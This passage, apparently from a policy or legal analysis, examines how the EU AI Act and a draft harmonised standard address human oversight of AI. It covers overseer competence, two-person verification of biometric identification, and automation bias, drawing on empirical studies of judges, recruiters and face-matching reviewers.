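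Many companies seem far from asking such questions. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams that have to document oversight under Article 26(2) point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows who holds a post, but not how many minutes that person has per applicant or whether anyone has ever respected one of their overrides.

### What the standard can say about the chain's staff

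A cited standard would give the chain no presumption of conformity for its choice of recruiter, so the draft oversight standard can influence that choice only through the software company. The contents list that DIN published has one sub-clause on training material for designated persons and another on the instructions for use. In February 2026, VDE expected the instructions to contain competency requirements for the deployer's overseers. The only heading in the list that mentions competency concerns the people who check remote biometric identifications.

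The chain must follow these instructions, so if they require an overseer who has worked in recruitment and completed the training, assigning a temp in their first week would breach them. Under *Article 26*, the chain still keeps its "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The two rules are compatible if the instructions describe what an overseer must know and be able to do, and the chain decides who fills the role and when they work. An instruction to employ five full-time overseers would be harder to reconcile with that freedom.

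In its risk management, the provider of a high-risk AI system must give "due consideration" to the knowledge, experience, education and training that it can expect of the deployer. Griesel and Matschak regard this as easy to satisfy, since a reasonable estimate is apparently enough and the provider has no duty to investigate. They object that the deployer depends on the provider's preparatory work, and they want providers to adapt the measures to the deployer's expected competence, not merely consider it.

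The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), might narrow the gap a little. It requires the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product law together. These standards may cover the part of the Act that contains Article 26, but they are meant for AI in regulated products, so they may help a hospital that uses an AI-based medical device but probably not the supermarket chain. The amendment also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26. These could explain to the chain what "competence" means, but following them would not give it a presumption of conformity.

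### A weaker duty to teach staff about AI

Article 4 of the Act covers AI literacy, roughly the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. It applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Before the amendment, both had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among their staff. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

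The legislators gave two reasons in the recitals. Companies had reported that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and data indicated that it particularly burdened smaller firms. Some of the work moves to public bodies. The Commission must publish practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states are represented, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

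This change could affect the recruiter indirectly if the "competence" in Article 26(2) is understood by reference to Article 4, as VDE explains it in its overview of deployers' duties. The legislators would then have lowered the requirement for overseers of high-risk systems without amending Article 26. The text suggests otherwise. The sentence about not guaranteeing a level concerns "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4, while Article 26 still requires the competence "necessary" for oversight. The recitals also describe the amendment as a way to ease compliance without reducing protection. On the better reading, the chain need not guarantee that a cashier who uses a chatbot understands AI, but it must make sure that the recruiter who oversees the rankings does.

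Article 26 starts to apply to hiring systems on 2 December 2027. Until then, the weaker duty is the only one in the Act that covers the recruiter's training.

### Four conditions and how to test them

Sterz and colleagues, who include computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, start from the purpose of oversight. If it exists to reduce risk, they ask what a person needs in order to avert one. Their answer has four conditions, and an overseer is effective if and only if all four hold:

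- **causal power**, the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- **epistemic access**, sufficient knowledge of the situation in which they decide;
- **self-control**, the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through;
- **fitting intentions**, a genuine aim of reducing the risks, weighed suitably against other interests.

Competence is deliberately left off the list of conditions for oversight. A competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, which makes the conditions more likely to hold but does not replace them. For example, an excellent recruiter is not overseeing the software if their overrides have no effect on it.

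For a standard, the conditions are useful because they suggest different tests.

| Condition | What it means for the recruiter | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An override changes who gets an interview | Enter overrides and trace whether each one reaches the interview calendar |
| Epistemic access | The recruiter can recognise a bad ranking and knows what to do about it | Present rankings whose errors the tester already knows |
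| Self-control | The recruiter is alert and free to act | Compare results at the start and end of a shift |
| Fitting intentions | The recruiter wants to prevent wrongful rejections | No direct test; look for conflicting targets and one-sided overrides |

Causal power is the easiest to test. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. The software company can rule out a broken button before it sells the program, but only the chain can find out whether a store manager is quietly rejecting applicants whom the recruiter has reinstated.

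Epistemic access can be tested by measuring the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that an overseer catches. But Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave vague how much access is "sufficient", because using a stop button on a factory robot takes less knowledge than making a medical diagnosis, and they say they do not settle how much effectiveness is enough. A tester could therefore establish that a recruiter catches 70 per cent of bad rankings and still not know whether to pass the recruiter.

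An overseer's self-control depends on the job as well as the person. In one example, overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders and the oversight fails. Testing a rested overseer would miss this, so an assessor learns more by also looking at working hours, breaks and the variety of the work.

An overseer can lack fitting intentions while meeting every other condition. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person may have plenty of power, knowledge and self-control, all of which make the harm worse. Override statistics might eventually reveal the pattern, but they would not reveal an overseer who doesn't care and approves everything, because that person makes no overrides.

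A more ordinary failure occurs when one person has two conflicting roles. An HR manager may have to invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness, but the only way to correct unfairness may be to invite people who look less suitable. An auditor can check for this conflict in job descriptions and targets, without having to judge anyone's motives. Giving the fairness check to someone who has no vacancies to fill can remove the conflict.

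The Act has little equivalent to this condition because, as Sterz and colleagues explain, its text focuses on actions and leaves out motives. The software company can do little about motives either. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to job design, says that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions and can only make suitable intentions more likely by making the work satisfying. The four conditions come from conceptual work, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are still needed to establish which practical factors promote which condition.

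### Evidence from bail judges

The easiest way for a standard to define competence is to require credentials, such as a law degree or five years in recruitment. American bail courts provide one of the best tests of whether credentials predict skill. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18 per cent of cases.

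The economists tested whether these overrides made decisions more accurate. By law, the judges' only aim was to release most defendants while limiting missed court dates and new arrests, which the study calls misconduct. Because some judges are more lenient than others, the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants was compared with an algorithm that released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

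The other problem was that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court's rota helped because it assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so all judges saw similar defendants. When a judge released nearly everyone in a risk group, those defendants' behaviour showed roughly how the whole group would have behaved. The economists extrapolated from these judges' cases to estimate the algorithm's results.

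About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. Their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same share of defendants at random, though the margin of error is wide. About 10 per cent beat the algorithm, and the better judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

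The skill seems to be real and not just luck. When the economists split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in one half predicted performance in the other, with a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for statistical noise. But years of experience, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor had no statistically significant relationship with skill. Police work was the only background that had one, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

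The override rate did not identify the better judges either. Better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They apparently differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

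These results should be applied to supermarket hiring with caution. With only 62 judges, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience. It included no lay people, so it cannot show how they compare with professionals. The judges usually decided from the report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, whereas a recruiter may interview the applicant. A recruiter also has several legitimate aims, which makes "accuracy" harder to define. Angelova and colleagues do cite some evidence from hiring, a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires.

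This gives drafters reason to doubt a clause that requires a number of years in the job. An assessor could verify it quickly, but it might not select better overseers. Requiring proof of skill is more sensible in principle but difficult in practice. The judges had about 610 cases each on average, and Angelova and colleagues still consider the estimates for individual judges generally too imprecise to show how well each one performs.

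The chain would have far less data. Suppose a recruiter hires 100 people the program rejected, and 60 are still in the job after six months, compared with 50 of 100 people the program recommended. Even if the recruiter were no better than the program, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. The chain also never learns how the people it rejected would have done, a problem the economists had to work around too. A practice test with known errors avoids both problems, because the tester can include as many errors as they want and knows the right answers beforehand.

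### Who protects the overseer, and who gets the blame

A recruiter's skill is of little use if they are afraid to disagree with the AI system. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 offers a model for dealing with this. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery and ride-hailing services. Article 10 requires them to have enough staff to oversee their automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override those decisions. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law.

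Article 26(2) of the AI Act also requires "competence, training and authority", but it sets no minimum number of staff and does not protect overseers from dismissal. A delivery company's overseer who reinstates a suspended courier has a specific safeguard under EU law, while the supermarket's recruiter who reinstates a rejected applicant has to rely on general employment law. A harmonised standard cannot create a right to protection from dismissal, but the software company's instructions could recommend that customers include one in their own rules.

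The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the technology and the company behind it rather than the operator. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

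If a recruiter signs off on each application after twelve seconds and the rejections turn out to be discriminatory, others can point to the recruiter's signature. But Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An overseer without these can't fairly be blamed, and can't prevent the harm either.

In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. These feelings do not establish who was in fact responsible. But the paper also recommends that, where oversight is meant to prevent unethical outcomes, designers ensure that the overseer has a real choice and the means to prevent those outcomes. A standard could require something similar.

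The prospect of blame also affects decisions. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, possibly because judges could share the blame for a mistake with the algorithm. Public pressure can also make judges more likely to follow recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

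The recruiter's incentives are similar. If they invite someone against the program's advice and the new employee steals from the till, the decision will be traced to them, but if they agree with the program and reject an excellent applicant, nobody will find out. Formal authority does not remove this imbalance. Reviewing a sample of the cases where the recruiter agreed with the program, as well as the overrides, would reduce it, because the recruiter would then have to answer for wrongly agreeing too.

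### The provider's reply

The software company can object that this is its customer's responsibility. It has never met the recruiters, it cannot stop the chain from assigning a temp, and Article 26(3) leaves the organisation of staff to the deployer. Making it answerable for the chain's rota would punish it for something it cannot see or change. However, VDE's commentary lists ensuring that overseers have "proper skills and authority" among the provider's tasks. The wording of Article 14 supports the company, because it requires the provider only to enable the people whom the deployer assigns.

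But the company controls more than it admits. It chooses what level of knowledge its screens assume, and it can test them on people at that level before it sells the program. It can supply practice cases and keep the override function locked until a new user has completed them. (Sending individual results to the employer would raise questions of data protection and employment law.) It can also write instructions specific enough for an inspector to check whether a chain has complied, such as "assign someone who hires for this type of job and has completed the practice cases" instead of "assign suitably qualified staff".

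The objection fails completely once the company relies on the overseer in its own risk assessment. In the earlier example, the company counted on a second recruiter at the chain to cut wrongful rejections from 3 per cent to its limit of 1 per cent, so it was already making a claim about the chain's staff. If the chain assigns a temp who catches only one mistake in three, 2 per cent of rejections will be wrongful, twice the limit.

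## Two-person checks of biometric identification

In the hiring example, the software company chose to rely on a second recruiter, but Article 14(5) makes a second person compulsory for one type of high-risk system, remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have confirmed it. This is the only oversight rule in which the Act sets a number.

### Which matches need two people

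Remote biometric identification means identifying people by comparing their faces, voices or other bodily data with a reference database, without their active involvement and typically at a distance. *Recital 17* of the Act defines it by this function, whatever the technology. In one example from the European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance, an incident such as a fight happens during a stadium match, and staff afterwards compare faces from the CCTV footage with a database to identify the offenders. A camera at the entrance that looks for banned fans falls outside the definition, because fans actively step in front of it. The two-person rule therefore protects fans wrongly identified from the CCTV footage, but not fans wrongly turned away at the entrance.

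The provider's oversight measures must "ensure" that the deployer takes no action or decision based on the identification unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. They need the competence, training and authority that Article 26(2) requires of any overseer. "Ensure" is stronger than the "enabled" of paragraph 4 because the two people must actually do the checking.

The legislators required two people to check each match because of the serious consequences of an incorrect one. According to *Recital 73*, the two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The recital adds that the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically.

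Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt only where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. The exception could still greatly narrow the rule, since several of the Commission's examples of remote identification are police work, such as identifying a burglary suspect from private CCTV. In a country that uses the exception, one officer's check could be enough to pursue the suspect, while the stadium would still need two people to ban a fan.

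### What the draft standard covers

The draft oversight standard deals with these systems in clause 5.8, which has five sub-clauses in the contents list that DIN published.

The first is "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". For example, the software can show the reviewers two faces without a name and release the name only after the second confirmation. This prevents the software from passing an unchecked match to the security desk. It doesn't prevent a reviewer from photographing the screen and sending the picture to a guard, so the provider also needs the deployer's cooperation.

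The sub-clause on the review process and interface has to cover disagreement between reviewers. If one reviewer confirms the identification and the other rejects it, the stadium is not allowed to act on it. But the Act requires "at least two" confirmations and sets no limit on how many people the stadium may ask. Read literally, the Act would let the stadium keep asking until two people confirm.

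A separate sub-clause covers documentation, where a provider could easily do too little. A log of two confirmations shows only that two accounts clicked a button. If the log also records rejections, the time each reviewer spent and what was on the screen, an inspector can see whether a stadium asked five people before it got two confirmations, or whether someone confirmed 30 matches in a minute.

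The remaining two sub-clauses concern the reviewers' independence and competency. How much these matter depends on how often reviewers make mistakes and how often they make the same ones.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

If each reviewer wrongly confirms a false match with probability q = 0.2, and the two make their mistakes independently, both confirm the same false match with probability q² = 0.04. Adding the second reviewer therefore reduces wrongly confirmed matches by four fifths.

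If their mistakes are correlated, the probability is

q² + r·q(1 − q)

where r is the correlation coefficient between their errors. The first term is the result for independent reviewers. The second is the covariance, r times the variance of one reviewer's errors. At r = 0 the first reviewer's mistakes reveal nothing about the second's, and at r = 1 they always make the same ones.

Requiring both reviewers to confirm a match also increases the number of correct matches rejected, because either reviewer can veto one. Two independent reviewers who each wrongly reject 10 per cent of true matches will together reject 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²). The table assumes the same correlation for both types of error.

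| Reviewers | False matches confirmed | True matches lost |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 10% |
| Two, r = 0 | 4% | 19% |
| Two, r = 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Two, r = 1 | 20% | 10% |

At r = 1, the stadium pays two reviewers but gets the same results as with one. At r = 0.5, the second reviewer wrongly confirms 60 per cent of the false matches that the first wrongly confirmed.

A correlation this high doesn't require the reviewers to talk to each other. Suppose that 80 of 100 false matches are easy to dismiss, and each reviewer wrongly confirms only 5 per cent of them. The other 20 are lookalikes, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 80 per cent of those. Each reviewer makes 20 mistakes on average. But they both confirm about 13 of the 100 false matches, instead of the 4 expected if their mistakes were independent, because the same faces fool them both. The correlation is about 0.56.

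Adding reviewers can also let more false matches through. If the stadium asks five independent reviewers and acts on any two confirmations, it accepts 26 per cent of false matches, more than a single reviewer would. A standard could prevent this by requiring the provider to fix in advance the number of reviewers and the effect of a rejection.

### How well people compare faces

An error rate of 20 per cent is realistic. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers in Maryland whether pairs of photographs, chosen to be difficult, showed the same person. Without any hint, volunteers mistook two different people for the same person in 19 per cent of cases. The figure was 25 per cent when a label beside the photographs read "same person" and 17 per cent when it read "different people".

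The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before saying "same", but did not make them worse at telling faces apart. Half the labelled group believed the labels came from a computer and half believed they came from a person. The effect was nearly identical in both halves, although more volunteers distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's.

An identification system only passes on what it considers a match, so everyone who checks its results in effect sees them labelled "same person". That makes 25 per cent a better estimate than 19 per cent for q, the share of false matches that one reviewer confirms. Two independent reviewers would then both confirm about 6 per cent of false matches.

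Professional experience doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, compared Australian passport staff with untrained participants on the kind of work the staff do. For each photograph, face recognition software had searched more than a million passport pictures and returned the eight most similar. Participants had 18 seconds to find the same person among the eight or decide that the person wasn't there. Untrained participants answered correctly in 47.6 per cent of cases, and passport officers who used such software every day did about as well, at 48.1 per cent. Specialist facial examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, reached 69.1 per cent.

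The examiners chose the wrong person less often than the others did, which is the advantage that matters for Article 14(5), but they overlooked the right person about as often. As with the bail judges, years in the job did not predict accuracy, which is another reason for the competency clause to require a test. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent.

The experiment included only seven examiners, however, and could not separate training from natural ability. The task was also harder than confirming a single proposed match, and the software was a decade older than today's. White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by their test scores, but in *Improving face identification with specialist teams* the gains from such selection were modest.

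If software improves until nearly every match is correct, reviewers will rarely see a false one. White and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people detected mismatches less well when they were rare. If rarity doubled q from 0.2 to 0.4, two independent reviewers would both confirm 16 per cent of false matches.

Reviewers can also overturn correct results. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports five experiments in which people used a simulated face recognition system that was more than 90.5 per cent accurate. They did better than they would have unaided but worse than the system alone, because they overturned some of its correct answers and missed some of its errors. Two reviewers who can each veto a match will overturn more correct matches than one would.

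### Does a partner make people more careful?

Researchers have studied pairs of overseers for more than 25 years, mostly with simulated control rooms and cockpits. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) described an early experiment with two-person crews. The crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong automated instruction and to miss a problem that the automation had failed to report. Training about automation bias reduced the first type of error but not the second. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

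This early experiment showed that the crews did no better, but did not measure how carefully each member checked. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) measured this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes, while an automated system made 144 diagnoses that they could check against the raw data. Participants who believed they were solely responsible checked 112 on average, compared with 85 for those who believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

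Each pair covered 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both members had checked at random and as diligently as the solo workers, they would have covered about 137. Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

Two further experiments did include failures. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people with a partner each found 25 per cent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked about as carefully as people on their own, the loss almost disappeared, and pairs did better than individuals.

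Stadium reviewers can't leave a case to their partner in quite this way, because the software requires both answers. They can still click "confirm" after a glance, believing that the other person will look properly. The experiments don't measure how often that happens, but the temptation is the same, and the log would still contain two confirmations.

Face comparison also provides the best evidence that a second opinion can work. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had 113 people judge the same 80 pairs of faces three times. Combining different people's answers improved accuracy more than combining one person's repeated answers. They explain that a group of average people can be very accurate as long as its members make different mistakes. Earlier studies they cite found similar gains from combining the answers of people who had never met, so reviewers don't need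 to discuss a case to benefit from each other. These studies averaged the answers or took a majority, but Article 14(5) requires both people to say yes, which reduces false matches but also rejects some true ones.

### What independence demands of the interface

The software company can prevent one reviewer from influencing the other. The interface should hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has answered, and should not reveal who is first or second. A note such as "confirmed by a colleague" would influence the second reviewer, as the labels did in Howard and colleagues' experiment. Separate accounts are also necessary, along with a check that one person isn't using both.

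Removing the software's influence is harder. The interface can withhold the similarity score and let reviewers judge the faces first. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried a version of this with 86 people, who saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. They accepted wrong advice in 0.9 per cent of all cases, compared with 2.12 per cent for people who saw the advice from the start. But nothing warned them when they had already made the same mistake as the AI. Counting those cases, they agreed with a wrong AI answer more often than the other group, in 2.82 per cent of cases.

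These figures also show that people and software tend to make mistakes on the same faces. Participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's, were wrong in about 11 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 26 per cent when it was wrong. A provider will therefore underestimate q if it uses ordinary pairs of photographs. It should instead use false matches from its own system. It can also estimate r by giving both reviewers the same false matches and counting the mistakes they share.

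Screen layout can also affect reviewers' accuracy. Italian police use a system called SARI, which returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage, and never declares a match. In an experiment modelled on SARI, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, found that when the wanted person was not on the list, untrained participants picked fewer innocent people if they saw several faces in a grid than if they scrolled through them four or one at a time. Two reviewers who use the same poor layout will be prone to the same errors.

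Recital 73 allows the operator to be one of the two reviewers, although an operator who has picked one face from a list of 50 already believes in the match. A provider can avoid this by sending the operator's choice to two other people. It can also mix in pairs that the system never matched, so that reviewers cannot assume the system matched every pair they see, and tell reviewers that it scores each of them individually. Reviewers also need enough time. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people rely more on the algorithm when they are in a hurry. Giving reviewers that time is difficult to reconcile with the recital's aim of avoiding delay if a guard is holding somebody at the exit.

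None of these measures helps with a real lookalike. The second reviewer then needs different evidence, such as another camera angle or the ticket for the seat where the fight began. Two colleagues who study the same blurred image meet the two-person minimum in Article 14(5), but with the lookalikes in the earlier calculation, both would say yes 64 per cent of the time, even if neither saw the other's answer.

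## Automation bias and what the Act asks about it

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output. In the face-matching experiment, volunteers accepted more false matches when a label beside the photographs already read "same person". A recruiter who sees a score before opening an application is in a similar position. Automation bias is the only human weakness that Article 14 names. The legislators required that overseers be able "to remain aware" of it, but they did not require anyone to reduce it.

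### Two errors and several causes

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a recruiter reads that an applicant ran a bakery for ten years, sees that the program recommends rejection, and rejects the applicant. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them to. If the program undervalues a common diploma and raises no alert, the recruiter may never open the file.

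An override button helps only a recruiter who has opened the file and disagrees, so it does not prevent omission errors. Alerts may encourage these errors, because a recruiter who has worked through 400 alerts has some reason to assume the other 6,600 applications are fine.

Relying on a system is not a mistake in itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. An overseer who accepts 95 per cent of a program's outputs may therefore be biased, or the program may simply be good.

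Psychologists explain the bias mainly as a problem of attention. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists many influences on it, including tiredness, personality and the social environment at work. Four of them matter most for a standard because the provider or deployer can change them.

Workload affects how much people defer to a system. A recruiter with 72 seconds per alert has little time to check anything, and people defer more to advice that is hard to verify. Past accuracy also matters, since a recruiter who has seen hundreds of sensible rankings will look less closely at the next one. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites experiments in which people who saw an AI system fail at the outset followed its advice less.

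The interface determines what people see first and how certain it looks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent text from generative models sounds more certain than it should, although none of the studies it identified tested this directly. The fourth influence is accountability. In the monitoring experiments with pairs, participants worked more carefully when they expected feedback on their own performance. Most recruiters, however, never learn what became of the people they rejected.

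Some of the effect has little to do with machines. According to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Gaube and colleagues found that wrong diagnostic advice reduced doctors' accuracy whether they believed it came from an AI system or a radiologist. The pattern was the same with the face-matching labels, so removing the word "AI" from the recruiter's screen would probably achieve little.

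### What "remain aware" requires

Article 14(4)(b) requires that the overseer be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the ...". This applies in particular to systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions made by people, such as the hiring program.

"Remain" suggests that the awareness has to last. A notice that a recruiter dismissed in January will hardly keep them aware in June, so a provider that takes the word seriously would repeat the reminder or build it into the work. "Aware" describes a state of mind rather than a result. A recruiter could know all about automation bias and still accept every bad ranking, and the provider would have met the literal requirement. Applicants would be better off with a recruiter who had never heard of the bias but checked every file with care, even though that recruiter would not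 be "aware".

The European Parliament had been more ambitious. In an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, it referred to experiments on automation bias and called for safety by design, training and meaningful oversight to "overcome" the bias. The recitals of the final Act contain no such passage. Laux and Ruschemeier found almost nothing in the legislative history to explain why the legislators chose this one bias. As far as they know, no earlier EU law names a cognitive bias.

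They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the provision as a duty to display a notice. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a provider has to find out whether its measures really make overseers aware of the bias. They also think that, since awareness is meant to reduce the bias, its occurrence could serve as evidence of a breach.

The second step is harder to defend, because the legislators wrote "aware" where they could have written "avoid". But a regulator may not need that step, because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight of the system as a whole. If users in the software company's own trials accept nearly every bad ranking, the company can hardly claim to have met that requirement, however good its warnings are.

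### Who controls the causes

Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for awareness of the bias, although the bias arises at the deployer. The software company controls the interface and the instructions for use, but the supermarket chain decides how many alerts each recruiter handles, how long shifts last, and how recruiters are selected and trained. A carefully designed screen will not help much if the chain gives each recruiter 72 seconds per alert.

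Article 26(2), on the deployer's duties, does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "competence" and "training" it requires should be read together with Article 14. They call this interpretation at least possible, and plausible. It would also require the chain to make its recruiters aware of the bias, as far as the chain controls the causes. The chain could reply that the legislators mentioned the bias in Article 14 but not in Article 26. Until a court decides, the software company can address part of the problem by stating a maximum workload in its instructions, which the chain has to follow.

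The bias also affects which systems count as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts certain systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, and providers assess this themselves. A system can qualify if it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. For example, a program might flag a teacher's finished grades as out of line with earlier ones. If the teacher changes a grade only because the flag appeared, the program has influenced the result, whatever its provider intended. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption.

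### Why a breach is hard to prove

A provider that breaches Article 14 can face a substantial fine, but someone has to prove the breach first. A single decision will rarely be enough, because the recruiter who rejected the baker may have had their own reason, and only a pattern across many decisions would suggest otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it too slow and expensive to re-enact each disputed process as an experiment. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions, such as what overseers learned about automation bias and how long they spent on each case. Logs showing twelve seconds per application would be persuasive evidence of inattention, but they could not prove what happened in any one case.

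Automation bias is also hard to establish because a biased decision is one that departs from the right decision, and often nobody knows what that was. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring. A provider decides that its system is fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But the employer may still judge the selection fair, and selecting one more woman would close the gap. EU discrimination law does not adopt the provider's threshold, and courts have relied more on context than on statistics. Without a way to settle whether the selection was unfair, nobody can show that the recruiter was wrong to accept it.

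This argument is strongest for judgements about fairness, and discrimination is one of the main risks that oversight of a hiring program is meant to prevent. The argument is weaker when the program misreads a date or ignores the third page of a CV, because there is a right answer and anyone can check whether the recruiter noticed.

### Two short clauses in the draft

Because the Act leaves so much open, Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias and on how people work with AI in general. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep their knowledge up to date. The "gold standard" would be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that the standards bodies will require such costly testing. As an alternative, they propose a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

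The checklist would better suit the Commission's demand for verifiable criteria. An assessor can check whether a provider has worked through a list, but would struggle to judge whether it has kept up with the latest research. But JTC 21 would have to revise the list regularly, and it has had trouble finishing even the first edition of its standards.

According to the contents list that DIN published, the draft oversight standard has a clause called "Automation bias and human factors", with one sub-clause on awareness and another on testing. This clause and the next both begin on page 21, so the automation bias clause takes up at most a page, compared with about two for the rules on remote biometric identification.

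The awareness sub-clause corresponds to the wording of Article 14(4)(b). The testing sub-clause goes further, and how much further depends on what the provider has to test. A quiz on whether users remember the warning would test awareness, and the login notice might be enough for them to pass it. Measuring how often users accept bad rankings would test the bias itself and demand much more of the provider.

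### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI system. The "applicants" were 528 people in Italy and Germany who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained two versions of an AI system to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" version ignored both characteristics.

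In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair version, and a third from the generic one. Their pay depended on how many sums the person they hired had solved, or how much the borrower had paid back. The screen showed each applicant's overall grade and a grade for each characteristic. Those with the generic version had also read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

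Even when the system clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They followed the fair version no more often than the generic one. Bankers with the generic version got back 109.8 points on a loan of 100, almost the same as bankers without AI. Following its recommendations would have returned 119.8.

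The generic version still made professionals' choices more discriminatory, and Italian applicants lost out. The results for gender are less clear. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, and the fair version removed this preference. The researchers' earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), concludes that the generic version turned the preference for women into one for men. The detailed analysis in the 2025 report describes only a smaller disadvantage for men overall, which reversed among male professionals.

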